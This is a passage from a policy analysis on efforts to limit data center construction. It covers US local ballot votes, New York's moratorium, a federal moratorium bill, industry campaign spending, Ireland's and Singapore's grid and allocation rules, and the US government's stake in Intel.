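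Other counts differ. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, counts nearly 40 towns. Whalen (2026), in *Voters across the country reject data centers*, reports 33 restrictions that had passed or were leading late on election night and roughly a dozen measures without results, for a total of about 45 measures. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, refers to thirteen states.

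Part of the difference comes from definitions. Whalen's figures come from Redbud Consulting's tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which includes a measure only if the question itself is about data centers. Advisory questions and voter-approval rules written to stop a data center qualify, but a general rule on industrial development might or might not. The tracker also leaves votes from earlier in 2026 out of its November count, while Ruddock links to a list for the whole year, which probably explains the three extra states.

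The measures also varied a good deal in legal force:

- In Ohio, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers above 25 MW. Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned them outright.
- A Wisconsin community will require voter approval for any development that costs more than $450 million.
- A Nevada community refused to allow data centers in an area called the Eldorado Valley Transfer Area.
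- Several Illinois communities and one in New Jersey answered advisory questions, which tell officials what voters want but don't bind them.

Outside North Dakota, some votes were only advisory and others concerned caps, so Mahoney overstates the results in writing that voters in those places either banned data centers or halted all planned facilities.

Mahoney puts the combined vote against data centers at 77 percent. Jessica Baker, a co-founder of the campaign group Conserve Ohio, told Ruddock that measures in Pataskala, Granville, Sunbury, Urbana and Trenton each passed with more than 70 percent of the vote. Conserve Ohio helped ten cities and villages draft charter amendments, and all ten passed. (Ruddock's article describes the amendments as supporting data centers, which is evidently a mistake.) More than half of the measures nationwide began as citizen initiatives, by Mahoney's count.

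The exception was Harwood, a small town in North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review requirements for industrial developments, including data centers. Applied Digital had already started building a large data center there in 2025, so the result was a weaker endorsement than a vote to invite one would have been.

### What voters were deciding

In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Whalen. The poll combined the two subjects in one question and didn't record how either one influenced the vote. Local ballots gave clearer evidence of which side voters took, but the questions on them were about land.

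Most Americans don't want data centers nearby. In a UMass Amherst poll that Whalen cites, only 11 percent said they would support an AI data center in their community. Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale* reports that Gallup found nearly three-fourths oppose local construction, including over 60 percent of Republicans. People who oppose local construction may still want data centers in other states. A Bowling Green State University poll comes closer to measuring general opinion because it asked about a temporary ban on new data centers, which 71 percent of the Ohioans surveyed favored, according to Trapnell.

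People oppose data centers mostly for practical reasons. In an early 2026 Pew Research Center survey, roughly four in ten Americans said data centers were mostly bad for the environment and for home energy costs, and about three in ten said they were mostly bad for the quality of life of people nearby. Very few thought data centers improved any of these. Jamil Davis, who organizes voters in northern Florida, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centers came up "almost every time" he knocked on a door. Local campaigns also talk about water, noise from cooling fans and generators, and the loss of farmland.

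Many Americans are also uneasy about AI itself. In a 2025 Pew survey, half were more concerned than excited about its growing use. It's hard to tell how much this added to the November majorities, because people voted the same way whether they were worried about their jobs or their wells. A developer can address worries about bills, water and noise by paying for its own power plant, recycling its cooling water and building a sound wall. If those worries explain most of the opposition, companies can resolve much of it this way without changing the AI they train.

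### New York's pause

In the New York State legislature, Assemblymember Anna Kelles first proposed a three-year moratorium, according to French (2026), *NY Democratic lawmakers, environmental groups continue push for data center rules*. The legislature shortened the moratorium to one year and combined it with several other bills. The resulting Responsible Data Center Development Act passed the Senate by 44 to 16 and the Assembly by 102 to 39 on June 4, 2026, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*.

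Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the bill. She had said that municipalities should decide, and she was running for reelection against a Republican who opposed any statewide moratorium. On July 14 she instead issued Executive Order 62, which made New York the first state with a statewide pause. Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026) reports that her staff called the bill complicated and said the order was the fastest way to act.

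| | Executive Order 62 | Responsible Data Center Development Act |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold for the halt | 50 MW | 20 MW |
| What stops | Discretionary permits from the state's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) | All new DEC approvals for large data centers |
| Length | Until the state finishes an environmental review | One year from the date the halt takes effect |
| Who escapes | Projects whose applications DEC had judged complete before July 14 | Projects that start construction by the date the halt takes effect |
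| Electricity costs | The state must consider ways to protect other customers | Large data centers must bear all the costs of serving them, in a separate rate class |

Both versions exempt some research facilities, and neither stops local governments from issuing permits, so a project that needs only local approvals can go ahead. The bill would also set requirements for smaller sites, including renewable energy and labor standards starting at 5 MW, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

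The bill is stricter in most respects, but its halt could end too early. The New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) stops permits for one year but gives DEC eighteen months to finish its own impact report, so permits could resume six months before officials have the study meant to guide them. Hochul's pause lasts until the review is finished, which she expects to take up to a year, though her order sets no deadline. She can also withdraw the order on her own, whereas only the legislature could repeal the act.

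The largest known project in question is a $19 billion data center that Stream US Data Centers wants to build at STAMP, an industrial park in rural Genesee County. Asked about it, a Hochul staffer said the administration expected the order to affect projects that still needed discretionary state permits, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). Campaigners are also fighting TeraWulf's plan in Lansing and a proposal at the Greenidge power plant on Seneca Lake, both in the Finger Lakes region.

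Inside Climate News counted four very large data centers operating in New York and applications for 39 more. The order cites nearly 12 GW of requests to connect to the grid. But the state is a small market so far. New York and New Jersey together had 657 MW of data centers in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 MW in Virginia.

Hochul won reelection in November, and the bill's sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, argued that the results strengthened the case for signing it. As of December 2, the bill had not yet reached the governor, according to Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*. This delay is normal in Albany, and Hochul often leaves contested bills until late in the year, according to Hughes (2026), in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*. New York governors commonly sign such bills in exchange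 for a promise of amendments, so the 20 MW threshold may be changed or dropped even if she signs.

Other states may follow. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a data center in a town that had lost its mill (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). Her successor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause. Ruddock reports that Georgia's next governor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has also called for one, and that Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa of Texas urged the outgoing governor during the campaign to impose one until the legislature could meet. A pause in Texas or Georgia would affect far more computing power than New York's.

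### The federal moratorium bill

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. It would immediately halt construction of new AI data centers nationwide. The halt would end only once Congress passed laws to protect people from dangerous AI products, share the economic gains with workers, and keep data centers from raising utility bills or harming the environment. The bill would also restrict exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable protections. Congress has not passed it, and President Trump, who wants faster construction, would almost certainly veto it.

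Sanders argues that AI is changing work and politics faster than democratic institutions can respond, and that a pause would let them catch up. The bill would also give companies a strong reason to want an AI law, because construction would stay frozen until Congress acted. At present, they can keep building while Congress debates the rules, so they gain from delay. The bill is the most direct attempt in American politics to use control of physical infrastructure to influence AI itself. Most local measures concern where data centers are built, while the federal bill would tie their construction to rules on the safety of AI products and the distribution of profits.

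Opponents answer that China would keep building during a halt and gain on the United States. This objection is weak against a halt in a town or in New York, which is a small market, but considerably stronger against a national one. Supporters can reply that American companies start with a lead in computing power, that they would keep every data center they already have, and that the export restriction would stop the newest hardware from moving abroad. These replies work for a short pause, but existing data centers fall further behind each year as chips improve, and the bill sets no limit on how long Congress may take. A six-month halt would do little harm to the American position, but the United States could lose its lead if the halt lasted five years. Supporters who want a long halt need some prospect of an agreement with China, which the bill does not provide.

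A second group of critics says a halt would delay benefits such as local jobs and faster medical research. Mark McManus, president of a union of plumbers and pipefitters, told Inside Climate News that New York's moratorium "kills good-paying union jobs." Supporters say that a pause only postpones these benefits, but a delay can harm patients who need a drug now. Supporters also say that lawmakers can exempt valuable uses, as New York did for medical care and research. But New York's exemption covers only facilities used primarily for those purposes. A commercial data center that rents some of its chips to a cancer laboratory would not qualify, and much scientific computing happens in data centers of that kind.

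Some critics on the left share Sanders's aims but doubt his method. They argue that a pause doesn't create a safety agency, public ownership or a say for workers. It leaves existing data centers with their current owners, who might even profit because a shortage raises the price of existing computing power. This is a serious worry because five companies already own most of the world's AI compute.

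Sanders's supporters can answer that the pause is a way to get such institutions, and New York's example gives them some support. Hochul's order came with a public environmental review, a working group on who pays for grid upgrades, and guidance for towns that negotiate with developers. None of this governs AI models, but officials are at least writing rules while permits are on hold. The federal bill calls for more ambitious rules but leaves all the drafting to a later Congress. If that Congress couldn't agree, new data centers would remain blocked and the country would still lack AI laws.

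### How much capacity opposition has stopped

Heatmap, an energy and climate news outlet, counted 25 data center projects that developers canceled in 2025 after local opposition. Together they would have needed at least 4.7 GW of power. The canceled projects equaled roughly 3 percent of the approximately 770 planned projects that Heatmap was tracking in the United States at the time. Residents were contesting 99, or 13 percent.

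Dollar figures sound more dramatic than capacity figures. Data Center Watch, a research project of the security firm 10a Labs, found that $98 billion of projects were blocked or delayed in about three months of 2025. At $30 billion per gigawatt, which Epoch AI gives as a typical cost, that is about 3.3 GW. The true capacity could be higher, because announced prices often leave out the chips, but the total includes projects that were only delayed.

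The effect of New York's later pause is hard to measure. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the halted projects at $10 billion, but the STAMP project alone would cost nearly twice that. The 12 GW in the grid queue is too high, since developers often file requests in several places for a project they will build only once. If a third of that capacity came from serious requests, the order would be delaying about 4 GW, nearly as much as developers canceled nationwide in 2025.

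Most of the cancellations Heatmap recorded came in the second half of 2025, and opposition has grown since then. A reasonable guess for the end of 2026 is that opposition has canceled 3 to 10 percent of planned national capacity and is delaying or contesting another 10 to 20 percent. The November votes add little to these figures directly, because many of the towns voted preemptively, with no project to stop.

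Even these shares overstate the effect on AI, because developers plan more sites than they build, and as long as chips are scarcer than sites, a cancellation mostly moves computing capacity elsewhere. Delays are still costly, because a chip that sits unused for a year until a building is ready loses much of its value.

### Campaign spending by the AI industry

Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by the AI industry, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its major donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. As a super PAC, it can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. In 2026 its network spent millions of dollars on races from South Carolina to Arizona, according to Ruddock.

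An affiliate, Build American AI, concentrated on Ohio. An analysis by the news site DeSmog, cited by Ruddock, found that the affiliate had spent at least $2.54 million on television. Ohioans then backed restrictions in all 21 local votes. They also elected Sherrod Brown to the Senate over the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, whom Brown had called "the face of data centers." The candidate pro-industry groups backed for Georgia's utility commission also lost.

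Ruddock concludes that the industry gained little from its spending. That seems right for data centers, although her article is an opinion piece and a few losses can't prove that the advertisements had no effect, since some of the margins might have been even larger without them. Beyond winning land-use votes, Leading the Future wants legislators who will oppose strict AI laws, and a member of Congress who owes it a favor may be more useful to it than a zoning decision in Ohio. Its spending could still influence little-noticed votes years later.

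### Tax breaks and secrecy agreements

Many states compete for data centers by exempting their equipment from sales tax. The exemption costs states an unusually large amount of revenue because data centers spend most of their money on hardware and replace it every few years. Ruddock reports that the subsidy tracker Good Jobs First projects a cost of nearly $3.3 billion in Texas.

The developer of the STAMP project has asked for $1.43 billion in sales tax exemptions, half from the state and half from local governments, according to Orleans Hub's *NY puts one-year moratorium on large-scale data centers* (2026). New York and Genesee County each charge 4 percent sales tax, so the request covers about $17.9 billion in purchases, more than 90 percent of the project's total cost.

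Hochul wants the legislature to repeal these exemptions for massive data centers. Repeal would give the state another way to influence data center construction without banning it. It would make a site like STAMP about 7.5 percent more expensive, which could push a developer into a neighboring state but would hardly persuade a leading AI company to train a smaller model. Repeal might also change local politics. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural Texans had noticed that the officials who were closing their schools were giving billions to data centers.

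Data center developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements before revealing who wants the land. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, found such agreements in 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with data centers that he examined. The secrecy is understandable, since landowners would raise their prices if they knew that a company like Amazon was the buyer. But it often lasts until shortly before the decisive vote, when officials have been negotiating for months and residents have only a few weeks to read the documents and object.

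Officials in Pima County, Arizona, had signed such an agreement over a data center known only as Project Blue, and journalists used public records to connect the project to Amazon. In August 2025, the Tucson city council voted unanimously against annexing the site, which would have given the project city water. The developer responded by switching to a cooling design that needed much less water and pursuing the project on county land.

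New York's bill would limit this kind of secrecy. The developer of a large data center would have to hold a public hearing in an affected community, with 30 days' notice, at least three months before DEC could approve the project. The notice would have to explain the project's expected energy and water use and list every tax break the developer had received or applied for. The bill does not require the notice to identify the AI company that will use the site or describe what the company will use it for.

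### Attempts to override local siting rules

Towns get their power to regulate land use from their state, which can usually take it back. West Virginia took back part of it in 2025 with a law that prevents counties and cities from applying their zoning, noise and lighting rules to certain data centers with their own power supply, which can leave them unable to block a project. The law also sends much of the property tax from those sites to the state.

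States have overruled local limits on oil and gas drilling. In 2014 voters in Denton, Texas, banned hydraulic fracturing by a clear majority, and within months the legislature passed a law that overrode the ban. In 2015 Ohio's Supreme Court ruled that the city of Munroe Falls could not use its own permit rules to block a well that the state had approved. A charter amendment protects an Ohio town's data center ban from the city council, but it may not protect the ban from a state law. The majorities of 70 percent in both Republican and Democratic towns are probably a better safeguard than the charter, because state legislators would have to defy them.

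Developers can also use existing law to challenge a local refusal in court. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township in Michigan refused to rezone farmland for a data center of more than a gigawatt, intended for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The township, which has a few thousand residents and a small budget, settled within weeks and let the project proceed. Some developers are largely exempt from local zoning, including Michigan's public universities. In nearby Ypsilanti Township, residents are fighting a data center planned by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory.

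The federal government has been more cautious about land use than about other parts of AI policy. President Trump has ordered agencies to speed up environmental permits and to offer federal land, where local zoning generally doesn't apply. But his December 2025 order against state AI laws told officials to leave rules on data center infrastructure largely out of the national law they were to propose. To override local zoning nationwide, Congress would have to challenge a power that both Republican and Democratic voters have recently used.

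## Limits on data centers in Ireland and Singapore

The November votes and New York's pause are too recent for anyone to measure their effect on computing power. Ireland and Singapore began limiting data centers earlier. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and now awards small amounts of capacity by competition. Ireland's grid operator has turned away new data centers around Dublin since the end of 2021. Voters did not directly decide on the limits in either country.

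### How the halt around Dublin came about

Ireland has limited data centers through its rules for connecting to the electricity grid, without passing a ban. The energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), writes the rules, and the state-owned company EirGrid applies them to the largest customers. In the four years to 2021, data centers added as much electricity demand as 140,000 new households a year, according to The Irish Times' *EirGrid halts talks with potential data centres over electricity curbs*. Nearly all of the data centers were in or near Dublin.

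On November 23, 2021, after advice from EirGrid, the CRU told grid operators what to consider before offering a data center a connection. They had to ask whether the site was in a "constrained" part of the grid, where lines and substations have little spare capacity, and whether the data center could generate its own power, supply some to the grid, and cut its consumption on request.

The CRU had decided against an explicit moratorium, but EirGrid regarded the whole Dublin area as constrained. According to RTÉ's *Data centre operators getting to grips with EirGrid's Dublin connection moratorium*, EirGrid began telling developers just before Christmas that they would get no new connections there until at least 2028. It confirmed this publicly in January 2022. RTÉ reported that projects already in the pipeline could go ahead and that EirGrid would consider sites in other regions case by case.

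*Ireland reopens the grid for data centres*, by the market research firm DC Byte, calls the result a de facto moratorium. It identifies only one project, built by EdgeConneX, that received its connection offer after the 2021 direction and has since come online.

### Electricity use after the halt

Ireland's Central Statistics Office, the CSO, publishes the electricity that data centers draw through their meters. The growth column below follows from its figures.

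| Year | Data center use (GWh) | Share of national use | Growth on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,240 | 5% | – |
| 2016 | 1,482 | 6% | 20% |
| 2017 | 1,762 | 7% | 19% |
| 2018 | 2,182 | 8% | 24% |
| 2019 | 2,490 | 9% | 14% |
| 2020 | 3,030 | 11% | 22% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 14% | 32% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 18% | 31% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 21% | 20% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 22% | 10% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 23% | 10% |

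Irish data centers used 91 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2021 and accounted for about four fifths of the growth in national consumption over those years. Their use could keep growing because the halt applied only to new connections. Data centers have 2 GW of capacity under contract, according to EirGrid's *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026), but their average draw in 2025 was about 0.87 GW. Operators can therefore keep adding servers for years under existing contracts. The CRU cites a forecast that contracted demand alone will bring data centers to 31 percent of national electricity use by 2034.

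Growth slowed from about 30 percent a year to 10 percent. This is weak evidence that the halt had an effect, because a data center takes years to build and fill, so most of the growth up to 2025 depended on decisions made before 2021. If the halt has a large effect, it should appear mainly in the late 2020s, when data centers use up the capacity in their older contracts.

### The 2025 connection policy

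On December 12, 2025, the CRU replaced the 2021 criteria with fixed requirements. Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets them out by the size of the grid connection in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit close to a megawatt:

- Data centers below 1 MVA are exempt.
- Those from 1 to just under 10 MVA must have generators on site that can cover their whole connection.
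- Those of 10 MVA or more must provide the same amount of generation or storage, on site or nearby, and sell its output in the wholesale electricity market. The data center can't draw its full load until this equipment is ready.

Every data center of 1 MVA or more must also match at least 80 percent of its yearly demand with renewable electricity from new projects in the Republic. Wind or solar farms that already have state support contracts don't count. Data centers have six years after connecting to comply fully. If a data center breaks the rules, the grid operators can reduce its connection capacity or make its supply interruptible.

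A 100 MW site running at full load would use 876 GWh a year and need about 700 GWh of new renewable electricity. Irish onshore wind farms average a little over a quarter of their maximum output, so the operator would have to build or contract for close to 300 MW of turbines, on top of 100 MW of generation that runs on demand.

News reports such as Energy Connects' *Ireland Ends Moratorium on New Power Links to Data Centers* said the policy had lifted Ireland's de facto ban around Dublin. Five months later EirGrid described greater Dublin as "fully constrained" because of the policy's new generator requirement. When a power line fails, nearby generators feed current into the fault, and circuit breakers have to interrupt it. In Dublin these currents are already close to the breakers' limit, so EirGrid can't connect the generators that the CRU now requires until it has built more high-voltage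 lines.

EirGrid sees room for 150 to 300 MW in total around Galway, Limerick and Cork, and it advises developers to assume that those areas can't take new connections before the mid-2030s. Developers have expressed interest in another 6 GW. On these figures, the policy can accommodate at most 5% of that capacity, so the halt has continued in practice.

### Singapore's pause and its allocation rounds

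Singapore has little spare land and hardly any room for wind or solar farms. Data centers used about 7 percent of its electricity in 2020, compared with 11 percent in Ireland. Because the government owns most of the land, it was able to pause new data centers in 2019 largely by no longer releasing plots for them.

It lifted the pause in 2022 but did not go back to approving projects as they came. Two government agencies, the Economic Development Board (EDB) and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), instead announce an amount of capacity, publish criteria and choose among the proposals. Koh (2026), in *Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy*, gives the results of both rounds:

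| | Pilot round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | July 2022 | December 2025 |
| Awarded | 2023 | August 2026 |
| Total capacity | 80 MW | 200 MW |
| Winners | Equinix, GDS, Microsoft, and AirTrunk with ByteDance | Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia, with 50 MW each |

Withers' *Singapore's second data centre call for application* lists several technical standards that proposals had to meet in the second round. Cooling and other overheads could add at most 25 percent to the computers' power use, and the building needed the top grade of Singapore's environmental certificate. At least half of the power had to come from green sources, such as biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen or solar panels built into walls.

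The agencies also judged what each project would do for the economy, including research with local partners. EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025) lists making Singapore a "trusted hub for AI and DC investments" as one aim.

Twenty proposals competed, according to w.media's *Singapore’s DC-CFA2 winners announced; third CFA possible* (2026), so one in five succeeded. EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected* notes that the awards are still provisional. The agencies will consider in 18 to 24 months whether to hold another round.

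These amounts of power are small for AI. If all 200 MW went to Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, with overheads at the permitted maximum, the four sites could run about 77,000 of them. That is equal to about a ninth of the computing power that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

Capacity awarded in the pilot round has also been slow to come into use. DayOne, formerly the international arm of GDS, is using its share to build a 20 MW site, and News Hub Asia's *Singapore’s DayOne breaks ground on first hyperscale data centre in Singapore* gives 2026 as the date for the first phase. Equinix plans to open its own pilot-round site by the end of that year. If both open on schedule, the new system will have taken until about seven years after the start of the pause to produce much computing capacity.

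### Johor's growth and how much of it Singapore caused

The Malaysian state of Johor, across a strait from Singapore, had only about 10 MW of data centers in 2021. *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, describes Johor as the "overwhelming" beneficiary of Singapore's moratorium and puts the gain at US$35 billion. Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba invested there. The property consultancy JLL expects projects planned or under construction to raise Johor's capacity eightfold to 7,000 MW, which implies that nearly 900 MW is already running.

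The growth of data centers in Johor is the clearest example of displacement in any of the cases so far. The timing fits Singapore's limits, and Johor is close enough to suit the many customers who want their data near their offices in Singapore. DayOne is building far more capacity in Johor than the 20 MW it has in Singapore.

But the pause can't explain all of Johor's growth. If Singapore had approved 150 MW a year without a pause, it would have approved about 1,050 MW from 2019 to 2026. It actually awarded 280 MW, roughly 770 MW less. Displacement on that scale could account for most of the capacity Johor has running today, but only about a ninth of the 7,000 MW it plans. Singapore could hardly have hosted the rest even under very permissive rules, because 7,000 MW is not far below the whole country's peak electricity demand.

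Two other causes of Johor's growth coincided with the pause. Demand for AI computing rose sharply worldwide after 2022, and Malaysia offered cheap land and power. Selangor, a Malaysian state about 300 kilometers from Singapore, has also attracted very large projects, which suggests that Johor would have grown considerably even without the pause. Separating these causes would require knowing which companies had wanted a site in Singapore, how large it would have been and where they went instead, but no public record shows this.

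Johor has since begun to set its own limits. It has vetted projects more strictly since 2024, and in late 2025 it banned two types of data center that can need up to 50 million liters of water a day. Berita Harian's *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus* (2026) reports that all 19 data centers now operating in the state are approved for a total of 21 million liters a day, less than half that amount. In February 2026 residents of southern Johor protested against a data center complex, which AsiaOne calls the first protests of their kind in Malaysia.

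In November Johor's chief minister, Onn Hafiz Ghazi, promised not to sacrifice residents' welfare to attract investment, according to Berita Harian's *Kesejahteraan penduduk Johor tidak dikorbankan demi pelaburan* (2026). An analyst at the property firm Savills told Reuters that developers were already asking more about Thailand. Each new limit in the region may therefore move some projects to another country, at least while there is a government eager to have them.

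### What happened to projects refused in Dublin

There is less evidence from Ireland, because nobody publishes a list of refused projects and what became of them. The refused projects do not seem to have moved elsewhere in Ireland. Matheson reports that 97 percent of the country's data centers are in Dublin, four years after EirGrid offered to consider other regions.

Some developers turned to gas. The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026) cites a CRU analysis in which 17 planned data centers would need as much gas as 2.6 million homes, more than the Republic has. Developers in Memphis and elsewhere in the United States have also generated power on site to avoid waiting for the grid. Irish policy is against data centers that run on gas with no grid connection, but the 2025 rules contain no specific requirements for gas connections. If such sites open, most of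 their electricity will be missing from the official table, which covers only metered supply, and the halt will look more effective than it was.

Other projects probably went abroad. The Irish Times' *Computing giants ‘pivoting away’ from ‘constrained’ Dublin as data centre hub* (2026) gives Dublin 15 percent of the data center capacity of five large western European cities, compared with 39 percent for London and 18 percent each for Frankfurt and Paris. But one year's figures can't show a decline, and other European cities also have crowded grids. In The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (2026), an industry lobbyist complained in October that connection delays deter investors. That is plausible, but lobbyists have a reason to say so whether or not many projects have left. Some refused projects may also have been duplicate applications, as in New York's grid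 queue.

### How people in each country can influence the limits

The Irish public has several ways to influence policy, most of them slow. The CRU, the energy regulator, consults the public before it changes its rules, and anyone can make a submission. It answers to a committee of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, and not to the energy minister (Oireachtas, 2024). Even the government's enterprise department had to make its case to the CRU through a submission in 2021 (DETE, 2021).

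The rules can change between draft and decision. The 80 percent renewable requirement was not in the CRU's draft of February 2025, and Matheson found its return in December "somewhat unexpected." It's unclear whether public submissions, ministers or the CRU's own staff brought it back. Once the rules are in force, the grid operators assess each application against them, and voters have no direct influence on this.

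Planning law gives individuals more power. Anyone can object to a planning application for a small fee, appeal the decision to a national board and then ask the High Court to review it. In 2015 Apple announced a data center in Athenry, a small town in County Galway. A handful of objectors appealed and then went to court, although many people in the town marched in support of Apple. The objectors lost in court but kept the case going until Apple gave up in 2018. By then Apple had built most of a data center in Denmark that it had announced on the same day as the Athenry project.

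Elected councils in Ireland have limited power to block data centers. In 2022 councillors in South Dublin, where many of the country's data centers are, voted to exclude new ones from the county's development plan. The national government used its planning powers to reverse this later that year. In 2024 the same council refused Google permission for another data center, partly because the grid lacked capacity. The council could refuse a single project on technical grounds more easily than it could ban all new ones.

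National politicians are under growing pressure over electricity bills. The Irish Times' *Households ‘put on the hook’ for cost of data centre expansion* (2026) covers a report suggesting that Irish consumers pay disproportionately more for power than large data centers do. The government still wants the industry to grow, and in January 2026, a month after the CRU's decision, it published a plan to attract data centers to "green energy parks" near new wind farms. An independent regulator protects the grid from a minister who wants quick investment, but it would also resist a minister elected to stop data centers altogether.

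Singapore's Economic Development Board and Infocomm Media Development Authority both answer to ministers, so a government that wanted a different data center policy could in principle have one within months. But the same party has governed since 1959, and residents get no hearing or vote on how data center capacity is allocated. The selection criteria are public, so companies can prepare and outsiders can compare the winning proposals with the stated aims. However, the agencies do not publish the scores or the losing proposals, so outsiders cannot check whether they applied the criteria fairly. The state therefore has strong control over data centers, but the public has little influence on how it is used. Ireland's system gives the public more ways to take part, although none of them leads directly to a decision about how much computing the country should host.

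### Conditions on energy and on AI

Neither country has used its limits to influence what AI developers build. The Irish rules cover power generation, renewable supply and location, and apply equally to data centers that train frontier models and those that store personal photos. In EirGrid's overview, AI appears only as a technical hazard, because the power demand of AI data centers can swing in ways that could destabilize a small grid.

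Singapore wants to attract AI, and its competition meant to ration electricity favors AI over other uses of the same power. The reasons the agencies gave for their choices in August 2026 included how much each project would add to the country's advanced computing for AI, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The published criteria set no limit on the size of training runs and require no safety tests.

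Singapore's agencies received five proposals for every award, so they could make companies promise research partnerships and expensive green fuels. They could presumably also have required companies to report very large training runs. However, all four winners of the second round mainly rent out space and power to other companies, and they often don't know what their tenants compute. To impose a condition on AI, the agencies would have to either make these operators include it in their tenants' contracts or award capacity directly to companies that develop AI, as they did with Microsoft and ByteDance in the pilot round.

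## The US government's stake in Intel

A government can also influence AI earlier in the supply chain by buying part of a company that makes chips. In August 2025 the US Department of Commerce became the largest shareholder of Intel, one of three companies that still try to make the most advanced processors. It got the shares in return for grants that Intel had already won under a 2022 law. The deal gave the department a large financial interest in Intel but almost no formal say in how Intel runs its factories.

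### Why a government would want part of a chipmaker

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A war or a blockade could cut off the AI chips that American companies design but do not make. Intel is the only large American company that both designs and manufactures advanced processors. It was the world's largest chipmaker for more than two decades, but TSMC had overtaken it by 2017. Intel largely missed the AI boom, and it lost $19 billion in 2024.

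A private owner might respond to such losses by selling the fabs and paying TSMC to make Intel's designs. That could suit shareholders, but it would leave the United States without an American-owned producer of advanced processors. A subsidy can postpone a sale, but the government loses its influence over the company once it has paid out the money. Shares preserve that influence for longer, bring in part of any profit and usually carry votes.

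The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided more than $52 billion for the American chip industry, mainly as grants and loan guarantees. Intel won the largest award. The Commerce Department's final contract with Intel, signed in November 2024, promised up to $7.86 billion for projects in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. Commerce paid in installments as projects reached milestones, and it could suspend or cancel part of the award if Intel missed a project's final deadline. The government promised Intel about $3.2 billion more under a second program, Secure Enclave, to make chips for military and intelligence agencies.

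According to *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026), an Intel shareholder's lawsuit, Intel had received $2.2 billion under the main contract by the end of June 2025 and had requested another $850 million that it had earned. The Trump administration disliked the program, and Intel had warned investors that it didn't know when the rest of the money would arrive.

### The terms of the deal

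Intel gives most of the terms of the agreement in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice that US companies file for investors after major events. The part about information rights comes from an Intel press release quoted in Ars Technica's *Intel details everything that could go wrong*.

| Term | Agreement of August 22, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Shares | Up to 433.3 million |
| Average price | $20.47 per share, when the market price was about $24.80 |
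| Source of the money | $5.7 billion left in the main grant and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave |
| Warrants | The right to buy 240.5 million more shares at $20 each, but only if Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its foundry business (its fabs); this right expires in August 2030 |
| Board seats | None |
| Information rights | None beyond those of other shareholders |
| Votes | Commerce must follow the board's recommendations, with a few exceptions |
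| Resale | Not before late August 2026, and then only in offerings to many investors |

Intel and the government call this a 9.9 percent stake. That figure is the number of new shares divided by the number that existed in June 2025. Including the new shares in the total makes the stake about 9 percent, and Intel has since sold more stock to other investors.

More than a third of the government's shares went into escrow, where a third party holds them and releases them as Commerce pays for Secure Enclave work. If Commerce never makes some of those payments, for any reason, it still gets half of the corresponding shares without paying for them, and the other half is cancelled.

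### What the shares can make Intel do

Shareholders elect a company's directors, who choose the chief executive and approve large investments. An owner of 9 percent could normally support a rival slate of directors or help block a merger, but the Commerce Department has promised to vote for the board's nominees and proposals and against anything the board does not recommend. It may vote freely on a proposal that would break the agreement or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government, and it does not have to cast any vote that would violate the law.

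If other shareholders proposed that Intel reserve some fab capacity for university research and the board opposed it, Commerce would have to vote against the proposal even if the president liked it. With 9 percent of the votes already against them, supporters would need about 55 percent of the rest to win. A Semafor columnist predicted that such agreements would weaken activist investors, who count on every vote. Paisner objects that the directors could have issued nonvoting shares but "grabbed the voting power" for themselves.

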